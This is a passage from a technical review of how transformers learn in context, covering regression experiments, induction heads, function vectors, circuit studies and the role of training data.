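Von Oswald and colleagues call such transformers mesa-optimisers, a term from 2019 for trained networks that run their own optimisation process. They expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

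### What deeper transformers compute

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, showed that a transformer can also implement ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalises large coefficients. With a penalty λ, ridge regression on the two examples above gives

w = Σ<sub>i</sub> x<sub>i</sub>y<sub>i</sub> / (Σ<sub>i</sub> x<sub>i</sub>² + λ) = 10 / (5 + λ)

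A penalty of 0 gives the least-squares answer of 2, while a penalty of 1 gives 1.67 and a prediction of 5.0.

They then trained transformers on problems with eight coefficients to see which method each would resemble. A 16-layer transformer's predictions closely matched those of least squares, with a squared difference below 0.01. With fewer than eight examples, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. In that case, the transformer's predictions matched the set with the smallest overall size, which least squares also selects by convention.

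When the researchers added noise to the outputs, the predictions matched ridge regression with a penalty equal to the noise variance divided by the variance of the coefficients. Ridge regression with this penalty gives the Bayesian prediction for this problem. The Bayesian and learning-algorithm accounts are therefore compatible here, because Bayes' rule specifies the best prediction and ridge regression is a way to calculate it.

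The algorithm a transformer most resembled also depended on its number of layers. One-layer transformers came closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the match was poor. Those with two to four layers were closer to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares.

Akyürek and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to read particular quantities from the transformers' internal activity. On a problem with four coefficients, a probe could recover the sums Σ x<sub>i</sub>y<sub>i</sub> from about the seventh layer, and the least-squares coefficients from about the twelfth. A textbook calculation would produce them in the same order. However, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the transformer may not use it to make its prediction.

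Matching least squares doesn't show which method the model uses either, since gradient descent eventually reaches the same answer. But methods differ in how fast they reach it, so Fu, Chen and colleagues, in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023), examined how the prediction improves from layer to layer. They trained a separate output step for each layer to read its prediction.

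They compared the layers with gradient descent and with Newton's method. Gradient descent is a first-order method, which means it uses only the slope of the loss. A second-order method such as Newton's also uses the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. In the example above, the curvature is Σ x<sub>i</sub>² = 5. Dividing 10 by 5 gives the correct coefficient, 2, in a single step. When there are many coefficients, the curvature is a matrix S, and dividing by it means finding its inverse. The iterative version of Newton's method starts with a rough estimate M of the inverse and improves it using only multiplication and subtraction:

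M<sub>new</sub> = 2M − MSM

With S = 5 and a first estimate of 0.1, the next three estimates are 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.1992, which approach 1/5. Multiplying each estimate by 10 gives the coefficient, and multiplying that by 3 gives the prediction.

| Step | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.63 |
| 4 | 5.63 | 5.98 |
| 5 | 5.81 | 6.00 |

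Gradient descent halves the error at every step. Newton's method squares the error at every step, when the error is measured as a fraction of the correct answer, so an error of 1/4 becomes 1/16 and then 1/256.

Fu and colleagues found that their transformer improved at about the rate of Newton's method, with each middle layer making about as much progress as three iterations. Gradient descent would have needed hundreds of steps to match some individual layers. Their transformers also handled ill-conditioned data, where the loss curves steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. Gradient descent is slow on such data because the number of steps it needs grows in proportion to the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature. For Newton's method, the number grows only with the logarithm of that ratio.

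This rules out one plain gradient step per layer as a description of these transformers, but it conflicts less with the work of von Oswald and colleagues than it seems to. Their deeper transformers had also beaten plain gradient descent, and a variant of gradient descent that first adjusts the inputs to correct for curvature matched them much better. Fu and colleagues mention later work in which a variant of gradient descent mimics the iterative Newton method, so the two explanations are not clearly separate.

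The exact procedure is still uncertain. Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer can perform one Newton iteration per layer, but the one they trained progressed about three times as fast, so their construction doesn't fully describe what its layers do. In *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) extended the constructions to logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, by showing that linear-attention transformers with additional layers can approximate second-order methods for it. These proofs establish what a transformer can compute, but training might produce a different procedure.

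### Changed data

An exact least-squares program works on inputs of any size, so if a transformer has learned that general method, its predictions should stay accurate on data unlike its training data.

Garg and colleagues' transformer passed some of these tests. When they gave all the example inputs the same combination of positive and negative signs but did not restrict the query, its error after 40 examples rose only from 0.0006 to 0.004. A method that relied on the most similar examples would have done much worse. Tripling the hidden coefficients raised the error to 0.028, but tripling the inputs raised it to 0.58, and shrinking them to a third of their size raised it to 0.30.

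Sensitivity to the size of the inputs doesn't rule out a learning algorithm, because gradient descent with a fixed learning rate is sensitive to it too. If the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) become (3, 6) and (6, 12), the right coefficient is still 2. But with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step takes w to 9, the second takes it to −22.5, and each later step takes it further from 2. With much smaller inputs, the same learning rate makes progress very slow.

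Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, trained transformers on problems with ten coefficients, using inputs centred on 0, and tested them on inputs centred on 2 and on 4. The transformers got somewhat worse at 2, though less so than a simpler kind of network, and at 4 they no longer learned from the examples. A network's performance on familiar data didn't predict its performance on unfamiliar data. These transformers therefore seem to approximate least squares only around the inputs common in training.

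The range of functions in training also matters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained one transformer on five kinds of wave, including sin(x), cos(x), sin(2x) and cos(2x), each multiplied by a random number. They trained a second transformer on those four and on sums of sin(x) and sin(2x). The researchers tested both on various sums of the four waves.

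Both transformers fitted the single waves almost perfectly. On the sums, after 31 to 40 examples, the average squared error was 0.049 for the first and 0.0015 for the second. On sums of all four waves, which neither had seen in training, it was 0.184 for the first and 0.0007 for the second. A statistician could fit any of these sums with least squares, since they are all linear in the coefficients. The first transformer had presumably learned a narrower method, such as identifying which wave the examples came from and then estimating its size. Training on one kind of sum was enough for the second to learn a method that worked for most others. A pretrained Llama 3 model that the researchers fine-tuned on wave problems had the same difficulty as the first transformer with unfamiliar combinations.

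Nearly all of these experiments use examples that are statistically independent of one another, unlike successive sentences in a document or successive readings from a thermometer. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, examined regression prompts with correlated inputs. They derived a formula for a simplified form of linear attention and checked it on more realistic transformers. If only the examples are correlated, and the query is independent of them, a prompt with ℓ examples is worth only

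ℓ<sub>eff</sub> = ℓ (1 + ρ) / (k<sub>2</sub> + ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ is the variance of the noise. To find k<sub>2</sub>, one adds up the squares of an example's correlations with every example in the prompt, including itself, and takes the average over all examples. It equals 1 when the examples are independent. If neighbouring inputs have a correlation of 0.5, those two places apart 0.25, and so on, k<sub>2</sub> is about 1.67. In a long prompt without noise, 100 examples are then worth about 60. The formula holds only if the correlations fade over a distance that is short compared with the prompt.

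The error falls if the query is also correlated with the examples, as in forecasting the next value in a series. The improvement was modest for linear attention and much larger for ordinary attention. Letey and colleagues suggest that ordinary attention can focus on the most informative examples. The gradient-descent construction uses linear attention, so it does not explain this advantage.

### Do language models learn this way?

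Lists of input–output pairs make up at most a small part of pretraining text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that researchers had conflated two claims. The first is that some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent on a given task. The second is that the weights produced by ordinary pretraining do this on any well-defined task. The regression experiments support the first claim, but explaining in-context learning in language models as gradient descent requires the second.

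Researchers trained the transformers in the regression experiments on the same task they tested, so training directly rewarded learning from examples. Language models develop this ability without it being the explicit goal of their training. This difference limits what we can conclude about them from those experiments, but it doesn't show that they use a different method.

Shen and colleagues also object to the weights that von Oswald and colleagues constructed. If LLaMA followed that construction literally, more than 99.99% of the entries in two matrices in an attention layer would be zero, but far fewer are close to zero in the real model. They add that the weights of GPT-J, an open language model, kept changing during training while its ability to learn from examples stayed about the same, so no single set of weights can be responsible.

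Neither observation is decisive, because many sets of weights perform the same calculation. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that only certain products of the matrices have to match their construction. A model could also represent the same quantities as mixtures of many internal numbers, and then few of its weights would be zero.

The construction's fixed learning rate is a more serious problem. In von Oswald and colleagues' published version, the stored constant is the learning rate divided by the number of examples, so it would have to change with prompt length. A constant that suits two examples can fail for ten. If the prompt repeats (1, 2) and (2, 4) five times, a learning rate of 0.1 takes w to 5 and then to −2.5, when w should be 2. Ordinary attention may avoid this because its proportions always add up to one, but the proof concerns linear attention.

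Another test is whether the order of the examples matters. Gradient descent on a whole batch adds up the contributions of all the examples, so their order makes no difference, but it does make a difference in language models. Shen and colleagues measured this by giving a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model eight labelled news stories in ten different orders, and they concluded that in-context learning is probably not equivalent to gradient descent. Their argument doesn't rule out methods that take one small step per example, because the results of those methods can depend on order.

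Shen and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning of the same LLaMA model and found that the two changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. This is evidence against Dai and colleagues' 2022 claim that in-context learning in language models is a form of implicit fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence against the idea of a temporary model in the transformer's internal activity, because the gradient steps in the regression experiments apply to a much smaller model than the transformer itself. Shen and colleagues describe the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent as an open hypothesis.

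*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) questions the measurements behind Dai and colleagues' claim. Untrained models, which can't learn from examples, had similarity scores comparable to those of trained models, so a high score is not evidence that a model has learned to perform gradient descent. The paper also points out that in a forward pass, a layer can use only what earlier layers have calculated, while in fine-tuning, each layer's gradient also depends on the layers after it.

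### Context as a temporary change to the weights

Dherin and colleagues proved in *Learning without training* that a context is equivalent to a temporary change to a transformer block's weights. This equivalence holds whether or not the transformer has learned anything resembling gradient descent.

A transformer block has an attention layer followed by a small network that processes each position separately. In the simplest case, the attention layer passes on a single number. Suppose this number is 2 when the prompt contains only the query, and 3 when it also contains the examples. The next layer multiplies the number by a weight of 4, so with the examples its output is 12. A weight of 6 would give the same output without the examples, since 6 × 2 = 12. In this sense, the examples have the same effect as raising the weight from 4 to 6, even though the stored weight is still 4.

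For a full layer, let W be its weight matrix, a the list of numbers it receives at the query's position without the examples, and a′ the list it receives with them. The equivalent change is

ΔW = W(a′ − a)a<sup>T</sup> / ‖a‖²

where a<sup>T</sup> is a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying (W + ΔW) by a gives Wa + W(a′ − a), which equals Wa′, the output with the examples. The change has rank one, meaning that it is the product of one column of numbers and one row. For a layer with a million weights, arranged as 1,000 by 1,000, two thousand numbers therefore specify the whole change. Many transformers also need a similar adjustment to a constant that the block adds to its output.

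The result is exact provided that a is not zero, but it follows from algebra and is true of untrained transformers too. Unlike the change that fine-tuning makes, ΔW also depends on a, which depends on the query, so a different query after the same examples generally requires a different ΔW.

Dherin and colleagues also show that each token added to the context changes the equivalent weights slightly, and that each change has the form of a gradient-descent step. This is a much weaker claim than von Oswald and colleagues' similar-sounding result, because the "loss" in each step is derived from the change itself and differs from token to token. Any series of changes to a matrix can be written as gradient steps in this way, including changes that make the predictions worse.

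The claim that a model optimises a loss requires a loss that measures how well a temporary model fits the examples, and evidence that the calculation reduces it. In the example with (1, 2) and (2, 4), the loss starts at 10 and falls to 2.5 after one step and 0.625 after two. Von Oswald and colleagues showed from the weights that a single linear attention layer trained on regression takes such a step. None of these studies has identified the temporary model, or the loss that would be reduced, in a language model reading film reviews or a contract. The identity that Dherin and colleagues proved can't show whether a language model optimises a loss, because it would also hold for a model that answers by copying the label of the most similar example.

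## Which parts of the model do the work?

Researchers test what a component of a language model contributes by changing its output during a forward pass. They can remove an attention head, usually by replacing its output with its average over many prompts, or swap its output on one prompt for its output on another. If the model's answer changes, the head was contributing to it. Such a change is stronger evidence of the head's role than a successful probe. Most of these experiments use open models with fewer than 10 billion weights and simple tasks such as naming a country's capital.

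### Induction heads

Here is a text with an invented name:

```
Tavik Orrel unlocked the gate. On the other side stood Tavik
```

The obvious next word is "Orrel", which the model has to get from the text. Two attention heads in different layers can do this together (for simplicity, treat each word as one token):

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head adds to every position a record of the token just before it. The position of "Orrel" now carries the information that "Tavik" came before it.
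2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Tavik" compares the current token with those records. The record at "Orrel" matches, so that position gets most of the head's attention.
3. The induction head copies "Orrel" from there to the current position, which raises the probability of "Orrel" as the next token.

The match depends only on whether the two tokens are the same, so in principle the procedure works for any name. It normally needs two layers, because an earlier layer must write the records before the induction head can compare them. GPT-2 seems to contain a variant in which the earlier head passes on the position of the first "Tavik" and the induction head attends to the position after it.

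In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They examined 34 models with up to 13 billion weights, and measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. In models with at least two layers, this difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

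Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models never formed them and barely developed in-context learning. Models that did form them became much better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" in the opening of the first Harry Potter novel. They also became worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" came before "Dursley". A head that copies whatever followed a word last time would cause this mistake.

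The researchers also intervened on the models, because two changes that happen together may have separate causes. The score that an attention head gives to an earlier position depends on a list of numbers called that position's key. The researchers changed the design so that each key could include part of the previous position's key, which lets a single layer do what the two heads do together. With this change, one-layer models learned in context, and two-layer models did so earlier in training than they had without it. The researchers also removed heads one at a time from small models of up to six layers. In the models with only attention layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

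For the larger models, the evidence for induction heads is only correlational. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from these models, and they had at most 15 snapshots of each model's training. They also point out that models may learn to combine heads across layers in general when induction heads form, so other mechanisms could form at the same time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a research overview, likewise cites the removal experiments as causal evidence for the attention-only models. Removing single heads can also understate their importance. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that many induction heads form in parallel and that weaker ones can take over from the strongest with almost no loss of accuracy. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that induction heads form more slowly when training uses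 longer contexts.

Some induction heads in the model with 13 billion weights did more than copy text literally. One attended to the matching word when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1", "blue pear: 3" and "March snake: 0", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type. Heads like these might explain much more than how the model repeats names, but a few examples aren't enough to tell how much more.

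The measure is also a problem. After the jump, a two-layer model and one with 13 billion weights had about the same difference in loss. But few-shot accuracy rose steeply with size in the GPT-3 experiments, so the difference in loss and few-shot accuracy can't be measures of the same ability.

### Vectors that represent a task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads behind few-shot answers directly. They gave a model many prompts that demonstrated a task, such as finding a word's opposite, and recorded each head's average output at the last token. They then shuffled the outputs in the demonstrations so that the prompts no longer showed the task. On these shuffled prompts, they replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average and measured

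effect of the head = p(right answer, with replacement) − p(right answer, without it)

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the researchers selected the ten heads out of 448 with the largest effects across tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task. They added this vector to the model's internal activity at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on six tasks: opposites, capital letters, capital cities, translation into French, past tenses and plurals.

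| Model | No demonstrations | Vector added | Shuffled demonstrations | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly with ten proper demonstrations, so they measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector restores. Accuracy on all queries would be lower. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued the phrase 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', it produced the opposite of the word 0.3% of the time without the vector for opposites and 67.7% of the time with it.

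*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) reports a similar effect using the model's whole internal state at one position. Prompts had the form "apple → red, lime → green, corn →". The researchers first ran the demonstrations with a dummy query, such as "plum", and saved the state at the last arrow after a middle layer. They then ran the real query without demonstrations and replaced the state at its arrow with the saved one. The saved state could not depend on the real query, and the later layers could not read the demonstrations.

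On 18 tasks with one-token answers, this procedure kept 80% to 90% of normal few-shot accuracy in models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights. Without the saved state, accuracy was 10% to 20%. The researchers also inserted a vector for one task into a prompt that demonstrated another. With demonstrations of the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, its answers matched the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time.

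Neither kind of vector could contain the answers to every query. A single vector for opposites works on words that did not appear in the demonstrations, so the word pairs must be stored in the weights. Function vectors also have much less effect when researchers add them in late layers, presumably because too few layers remain to carry out the task. This fits with *From Compression to Expansion* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which found that early layers compress the demonstrations into information about the task and later layers combine that information with the query.

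Most of these tasks are familiar from ordinary text, so the vectors are good evidence of a mechanism for task recognition. A vector for labelling animals "plim" and tools "tosk" would also have to carry two new associations. Hendel and colleagues accept that complex tasks may need more than one vector, and they don't explain how a model forms a vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) suggests that a task vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations, but calls the mechanism poorly understood.

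### Removing both kinds of head

Induction heads and function vectors were both candidates for the main cause of in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They removed between 1% and 20% of the heads, starting with the highest-scoring induction heads or function-vector heads, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more, and the gap was wider in larger models.

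Few heads scored in the top 2% on both measures, but function-vector heads usually ranked around the top 5% to 10% as induction heads, and vice versa. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test without removing any head that was also among the strongest of the other kind. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads now did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

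They attribute the conflict with Olsson and colleagues mainly to the choice of measure. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Induction heads therefore matter more for predicting later parts of ordinary text, while function-vector heads matter more for following demonstrations. Earlier removal experiments had also counted heads that do both jobs as induction heads. Model size contributed too, since the two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model.

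The comparison favours function-vector heads somewhat, because researchers identify them by their effect on few-shot answers but identify induction heads by where they attend in repeated random text. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by choosing and testing the function-vector heads on different tasks. But most of the test tasks relied on familiar relations between words, which give an induction head little to copy. Induction heads would presumably matter much more on Niu and colleagues' strings of repeated random tokens.

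The two kinds of head also seem related in their development. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, when few-shot accuracy began to rise. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and kept getting stronger. Many started as induction heads, but no function-vector heads became induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that copying may be a stepping stone to the more abstract mechanism. Testing this would require suppressing induction heads during training and seeing whether function-vector heads still form.

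### Copying meanings and abstract roles

A head can also copy something more abstract than a token. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes concept-level induction heads, which attend to the ends of multi-token words and copy the whole word or its meaning. These heads are responsible for tasks such as translating single words, while ordinary induction heads are essential for copying nonsense. When the researchers removed the ordinary heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly.

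Copying a meaning still isn't enough for a pattern like this one:

```
lamp  river lamp
stone cup   stone
leaf  door
```

The answer is "leaf", but an ordinary induction head can't find it by looking for an earlier "door", because there isn't one. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports a three-stage process for problems of this kind in a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights. Symbol abstraction heads in early layers represent words by their role in the row, such as "same as the first". Symbolic induction heads in middle layers then predict the role of the missing word, and retrieval heads in late layers find the word with that role.

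*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) studied the same mechanism in smaller models. The 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 needed up to ten examples to match the accuracy that the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 reached with two. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) found symbol abstraction heads in transformers trained from scratch on a task of this type, so such heads can form without vast amounts of text.

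These results seem to contradict Niu and colleagues' conclusion that in-context learning is not the execution of a symbolic algorithm. But a head may represent roles unreliably for rare tokens. The models may also have formed such heads for some patterns, such as repetition, and not for others, such as "take the second of four". Yang and colleagues' model was also nearly six times the size of the largest one that Niu and colleagues tested.

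### How the model combines its demonstrations

A function vector reflects all the demonstrations, so the model must have combined them somewhere. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (*Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, 2025) traced how the 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 does this. They used five tasks on which the model was at least 88% accurate: copying, past tenses, capital letters, countries' capitals and athletes' sports. They cut the flow of information between chosen parts of the prompt by replacing it with information from prompts of random words.

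The researchers first kept only the simplest route, in which each output position receives information about its own input and the last position gathers information from all the outputs. This preserved at least 85% of the model's accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capital letters and countries' capitals. The model also needed links from earlier examples to later ones. Restoring those links brought accuracy with ten examples back to at least 90% of the original, and the same held for versions with 9 and 27 billion weights. Most of the links between examples were in lower layers, while the last position gathered information mainly in middle and upper layers. Most of the function-vector heads were among the heads that gathered this information.

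The links mattered most when examples were ambiguous. The pair "put → put", for example, could demonstrate either the past tense or plain copying. When seven of ten examples were ambiguous, the full model still gave the past tense 95% of the time, compared with 56% for the simple route alone. The ambiguous pairs changed how the model represented clear pairs, such as "go → went", rather than the other way around. When the researchers replaced the clear pairs' representations with ones from a prompt that had no ambiguous pairs, accuracy fell sharply.

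Their experiments also help explain why random labels sometimes do so little harm. On the athletes task, the model kept more than 90% of its accuracy when the examples paired athletes with mismatched sports, which showed only that the inputs were athletes and the outputs were sports. On the other four tasks, mismatched pairs made the model fail, so it needed the actual relation between input and output.

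Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied a case that function vectors do not explain, in which sentences of two classes carry arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". They tested Qwen3, SmolLM3 and Llama 3.2, each with 3 to 4 billion weights, on up to twelve demonstrations. In Qwen3, about twenty heads in the middle layers write each sentence's class into the position of its label, so that "complaint", for instance, is stored with "bar". At the query, about ninety heads in the upper layers, called readers, compare the new sentence's class with the stored ones and copy the labels whose classes match.

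When the researchers replaced a demonstration's sentence with another of the same class, the result hardly changed, but using a sentence of the other class changed it a great deal. The model therefore uses the stored class and almost nothing else about the sentence.

Gao and Gao measured performance as the log probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. Removing twenty reader heads from Qwen3 lowered this margin by 0.74, while removing twenty random heads made almost no difference. Removing 24 other heads, which work against the most recent label, nearly tripled the margin but made the model favour whichever label came last. No single head changed the margin by more than 0.14, so a search for one responsible head would have missed the mechanism.

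The readers work properly only when some label in the prompt has occurred twice. Qwen3 gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example of each class, and 96% of the time with six examples of each. In all three models, a signal for repeated labels triggered label reading, but removing the heads that detect repetition reduced reading as expected only in Qwen3.

The models never learned some rules, such as those about the third letter of a word, and they had no simple internal representation of these features at the query. When the researchers inserted the missing class information at the labels, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%, so the later steps could use the information once it was there. Learning a new label thus seems to depend on whether the model already represents the difference between the classes in a usable form.

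The same study helps explain why models resist flipped labels. When the labels are meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food", the margin is the sum of a part that follows the demonstrations and a part that follows the words' meanings. In Qwen3 these were about 2.9 and 2.5, for a total of 5.4. When the researchers swapped the labels, the part from meaning was subtracted instead of added, leaving only about 0.3. That part mostly bypasses the circuit that processes the demonstrations, so training could strengthen one without the other.

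### What this implies for the Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts

The Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts describe the same process as the account based on attention heads and vectors, but at different levels. The heads and vectors are the parts of the model that would have to carry out that process, so one model could fit all three descriptions.

A function vector would be a natural place for a model to store the probabilities of different tasks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found something like this in small transformers trained on sequences from several random processes. Their task vectors represented the posterior probability of each process, not just how often one state followed another. Nobody has shown this for the vectors in Todd and colleagues' much larger language models.

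The ambiguous verbs are harder to explain with a simple Bayesian circuit. Under Bayes' rule, "put → put" leaves the odds between copying and the past tense unchanged, because both tasks predict it, while a single "go → went" rules out copying. If the examples are independent, a model could work out the evidence from each one separately and multiply the results. Gemma 2 usually gives the answer this calculation would give, but reaches it differently. The ambiguous examples bias it towards copying unless the representations of the clear examples include information from the ambiguous ones.

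The simplest gradient-descent construction requires a head to weight each example by its similarity to the query. Bakalova and colleagues found no sign of this in their five tasks. When they replaced the information that determines the heads' attention with information from other valid prompts for the same task, accuracy hardly changed. This makes sense for capital cities, because an example about France is no more useful for finding Peru's capital than one about Japan. With arbitrary labels, only examples of the query's class carry the label to copy, and Gao and Gao's readers do weight examples by how well they match the query.

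The readers' procedure resembles nearest-neighbour classification, a standard learning method that stores labelled examples and answers with the labels of those most like the query. This method doesn't fit coefficients or reduce a loss. Even these readers don't perform the gradient step from the regression experiments, in which every further example adds to a running sum. One reader in Qwen3 gave 18% of its attention to the matching labels when there were six and 19% when there were nine, so additional examples mostly shared a fixed total. Olsson and colleagues also reported no evidence of mesa-optimisers in their models, though their experiments mainly tested for copying.

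## Why does training produce in-context learning?

Pretraining scores a model only on how well it predicts the next token. That score doesn't directly measure learning from examples, and ordinary text contains few lists of labelled examples. But the text comes from many different sources, and Xie and colleagues argued that inferring what kind of document it has been given helps a model predict the rest.

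### Text from many sources

Suppose the training text consists of weather diaries. Half come from a wet town, where it rains on 90% of days, and half from a dry town, where it rains on 10%. No diary names its town. Over the whole collection it rains on half the days, so a model can do no better than give rain a probability of 0.5 unless it uses the earlier entries in a diary to infer the town.

| Days already read | Lowest possible average loss on the next day |
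|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.37 |
| Enough to be sure of the town | 0.33 |

Lowering the loss below 0.69 therefore requires the model to use the earlier days.

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, make this argument in general form. The loss on a passage is the sum of the losses on its tokens, and at every position ℓ

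c<sub>ℓ</sub> ≥ h<sub>ℓ</sub>

where c<sub>ℓ</sub> is the model's average loss at that position and h<sub>ℓ</sub> is the uncertainty about the token that remains for a perfect predictor who has read everything before it. The two are equal only if the model's probabilities match the true ones. If the statistics of the text are the same at every position, h<sub>ℓ</sub> can only fall or stay level as ℓ grows, because more context never makes a perfect predictor less certain on average. A model that has reached the lowest possible loss must therefore predict better later in the text wherever h<sub>ℓ</sub> falls. This improvement is what Riechers and colleagues mean by in-context learning, and Olsson and colleagues measured much the same thing when they compared the loss on the 50th and 500th tokens.

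To check the theory, Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on artificial sources for which they could calculate h<sub>ℓ</sub> exactly. Tosses of a single biased coin produced no in-context learning, because the weights can store the bias and earlier tosses add no information. For a source that never produces two 1s in a row, one token of context was enough. Another source always puts an even number of 1s between two 0s, so predicting the next token can require a long context, and the loss fell gradually as the context grew. In all three cases, the transformers' losses approached the calculated curve as training went on.

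How quickly a model adapts to one source also depends on the other sources in its training data. If only 1% of the diaries came from the dry town, a perfect predictor would need three dry days in a row, instead of one, before the dry town became the more likely source.

Riechers and colleagues prove that in-context learning, as they define it and on text like the training text, is a mathematically inevitable result of successful pretraining. Their proof doesn't cover tasks absent from training. It also doesn't settle whether a model reaches low loss by storing an answer in its weights or by reading it from the context, when either would work.

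### Which data favour learning from context

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) built training data that let a transformer predict labels either from memory or from context. The data came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence showed eight labelled drawings, then a ninth whose label the transformer had to predict. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the transformer could memorise it. In some sequences, called bursty, three of the eight drawings showed the same character as the ninth, so the transformer could also copy the label from there.

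They then ran two tests, each solvable by only one of the methods. To measure in-context learning, they showed the transformer new characters and assigned the labels 0 and 1 at random for each sequence. To measure in-weights learning, they used familiar characters with their usual labels but left the query's character out of the context.

In-context learning improved and in-weights learning got worse as the share of bursty sequences rose. The same happened when the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again when rotated and mirrored copies brought it to 12,800. In-context learning needed both burstiness and a large number of characters. It also improved when each character had several possible labels, only one of which applied within a given sequence, and when drawings of the same character varied more. Chan and colleagues had not expected variation to help, because it makes the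 problem harder, but it apparently made memorising harder still.

Ordinary text has all these properties. A minor character's name may occur fifty times in one novel and nowhere else in the training text, so a model gains little from storing it in the weights but a lot from copying it from an earlier page. A word like "bank" means different things in different documents but usually keeps one meaning within a document.

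Most of these transformers learned either from context or in their weights, whereas language models do both. Chan and colleagues got both in one transformer by making some characters much more common than others, according to

frequency of the x-th most common character ∝ 1/x<sup>α</sup>

With α = 0, all characters are equally common. With α = 1, the tenth most common character appears a tenth as often as the first, and the top ten out of 12,800 make up about 29% of all appearances. At that setting, the transformer memorised the labels of the ten most common characters but never those of the rare ones, and it could still learn the labels of new characters from context. Greater skew eliminated in-context learning. The frequencies of English words also follow this formula with α close to 1, but Chan and colleagues treat the match as a coincidence and expect the best value to vary with the training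 set-up.

Chan and colleagues' recurrent networks, including LSTMs, never did better than guessing on the in-context test, even with the same data and number of weights as the transformer. This is hard to reconcile with Xie and colleagues' LSTM, which outperformed their transformers, and with Riechers and colleagues' claim that their argument applies to any type of network. But that argument is about networks that have reached the lowest loss, and Chan and colleagues' recurrent networks may have been far from it, since they were also worse than the transformer at in-weights learning. Their task was also harder, because they had to keep eight drawings and their labels in a memory of fixed size, while Xie and colleagues' LSTM only had to tell five concepts apart.

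The distribution of training data also affects how people learn. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) taught a rule-learning task to 530 people and to transformers, varying how diverse and repetitive the examples were. The people and the transformers responded in very similar ways.

### How many tasks are enough

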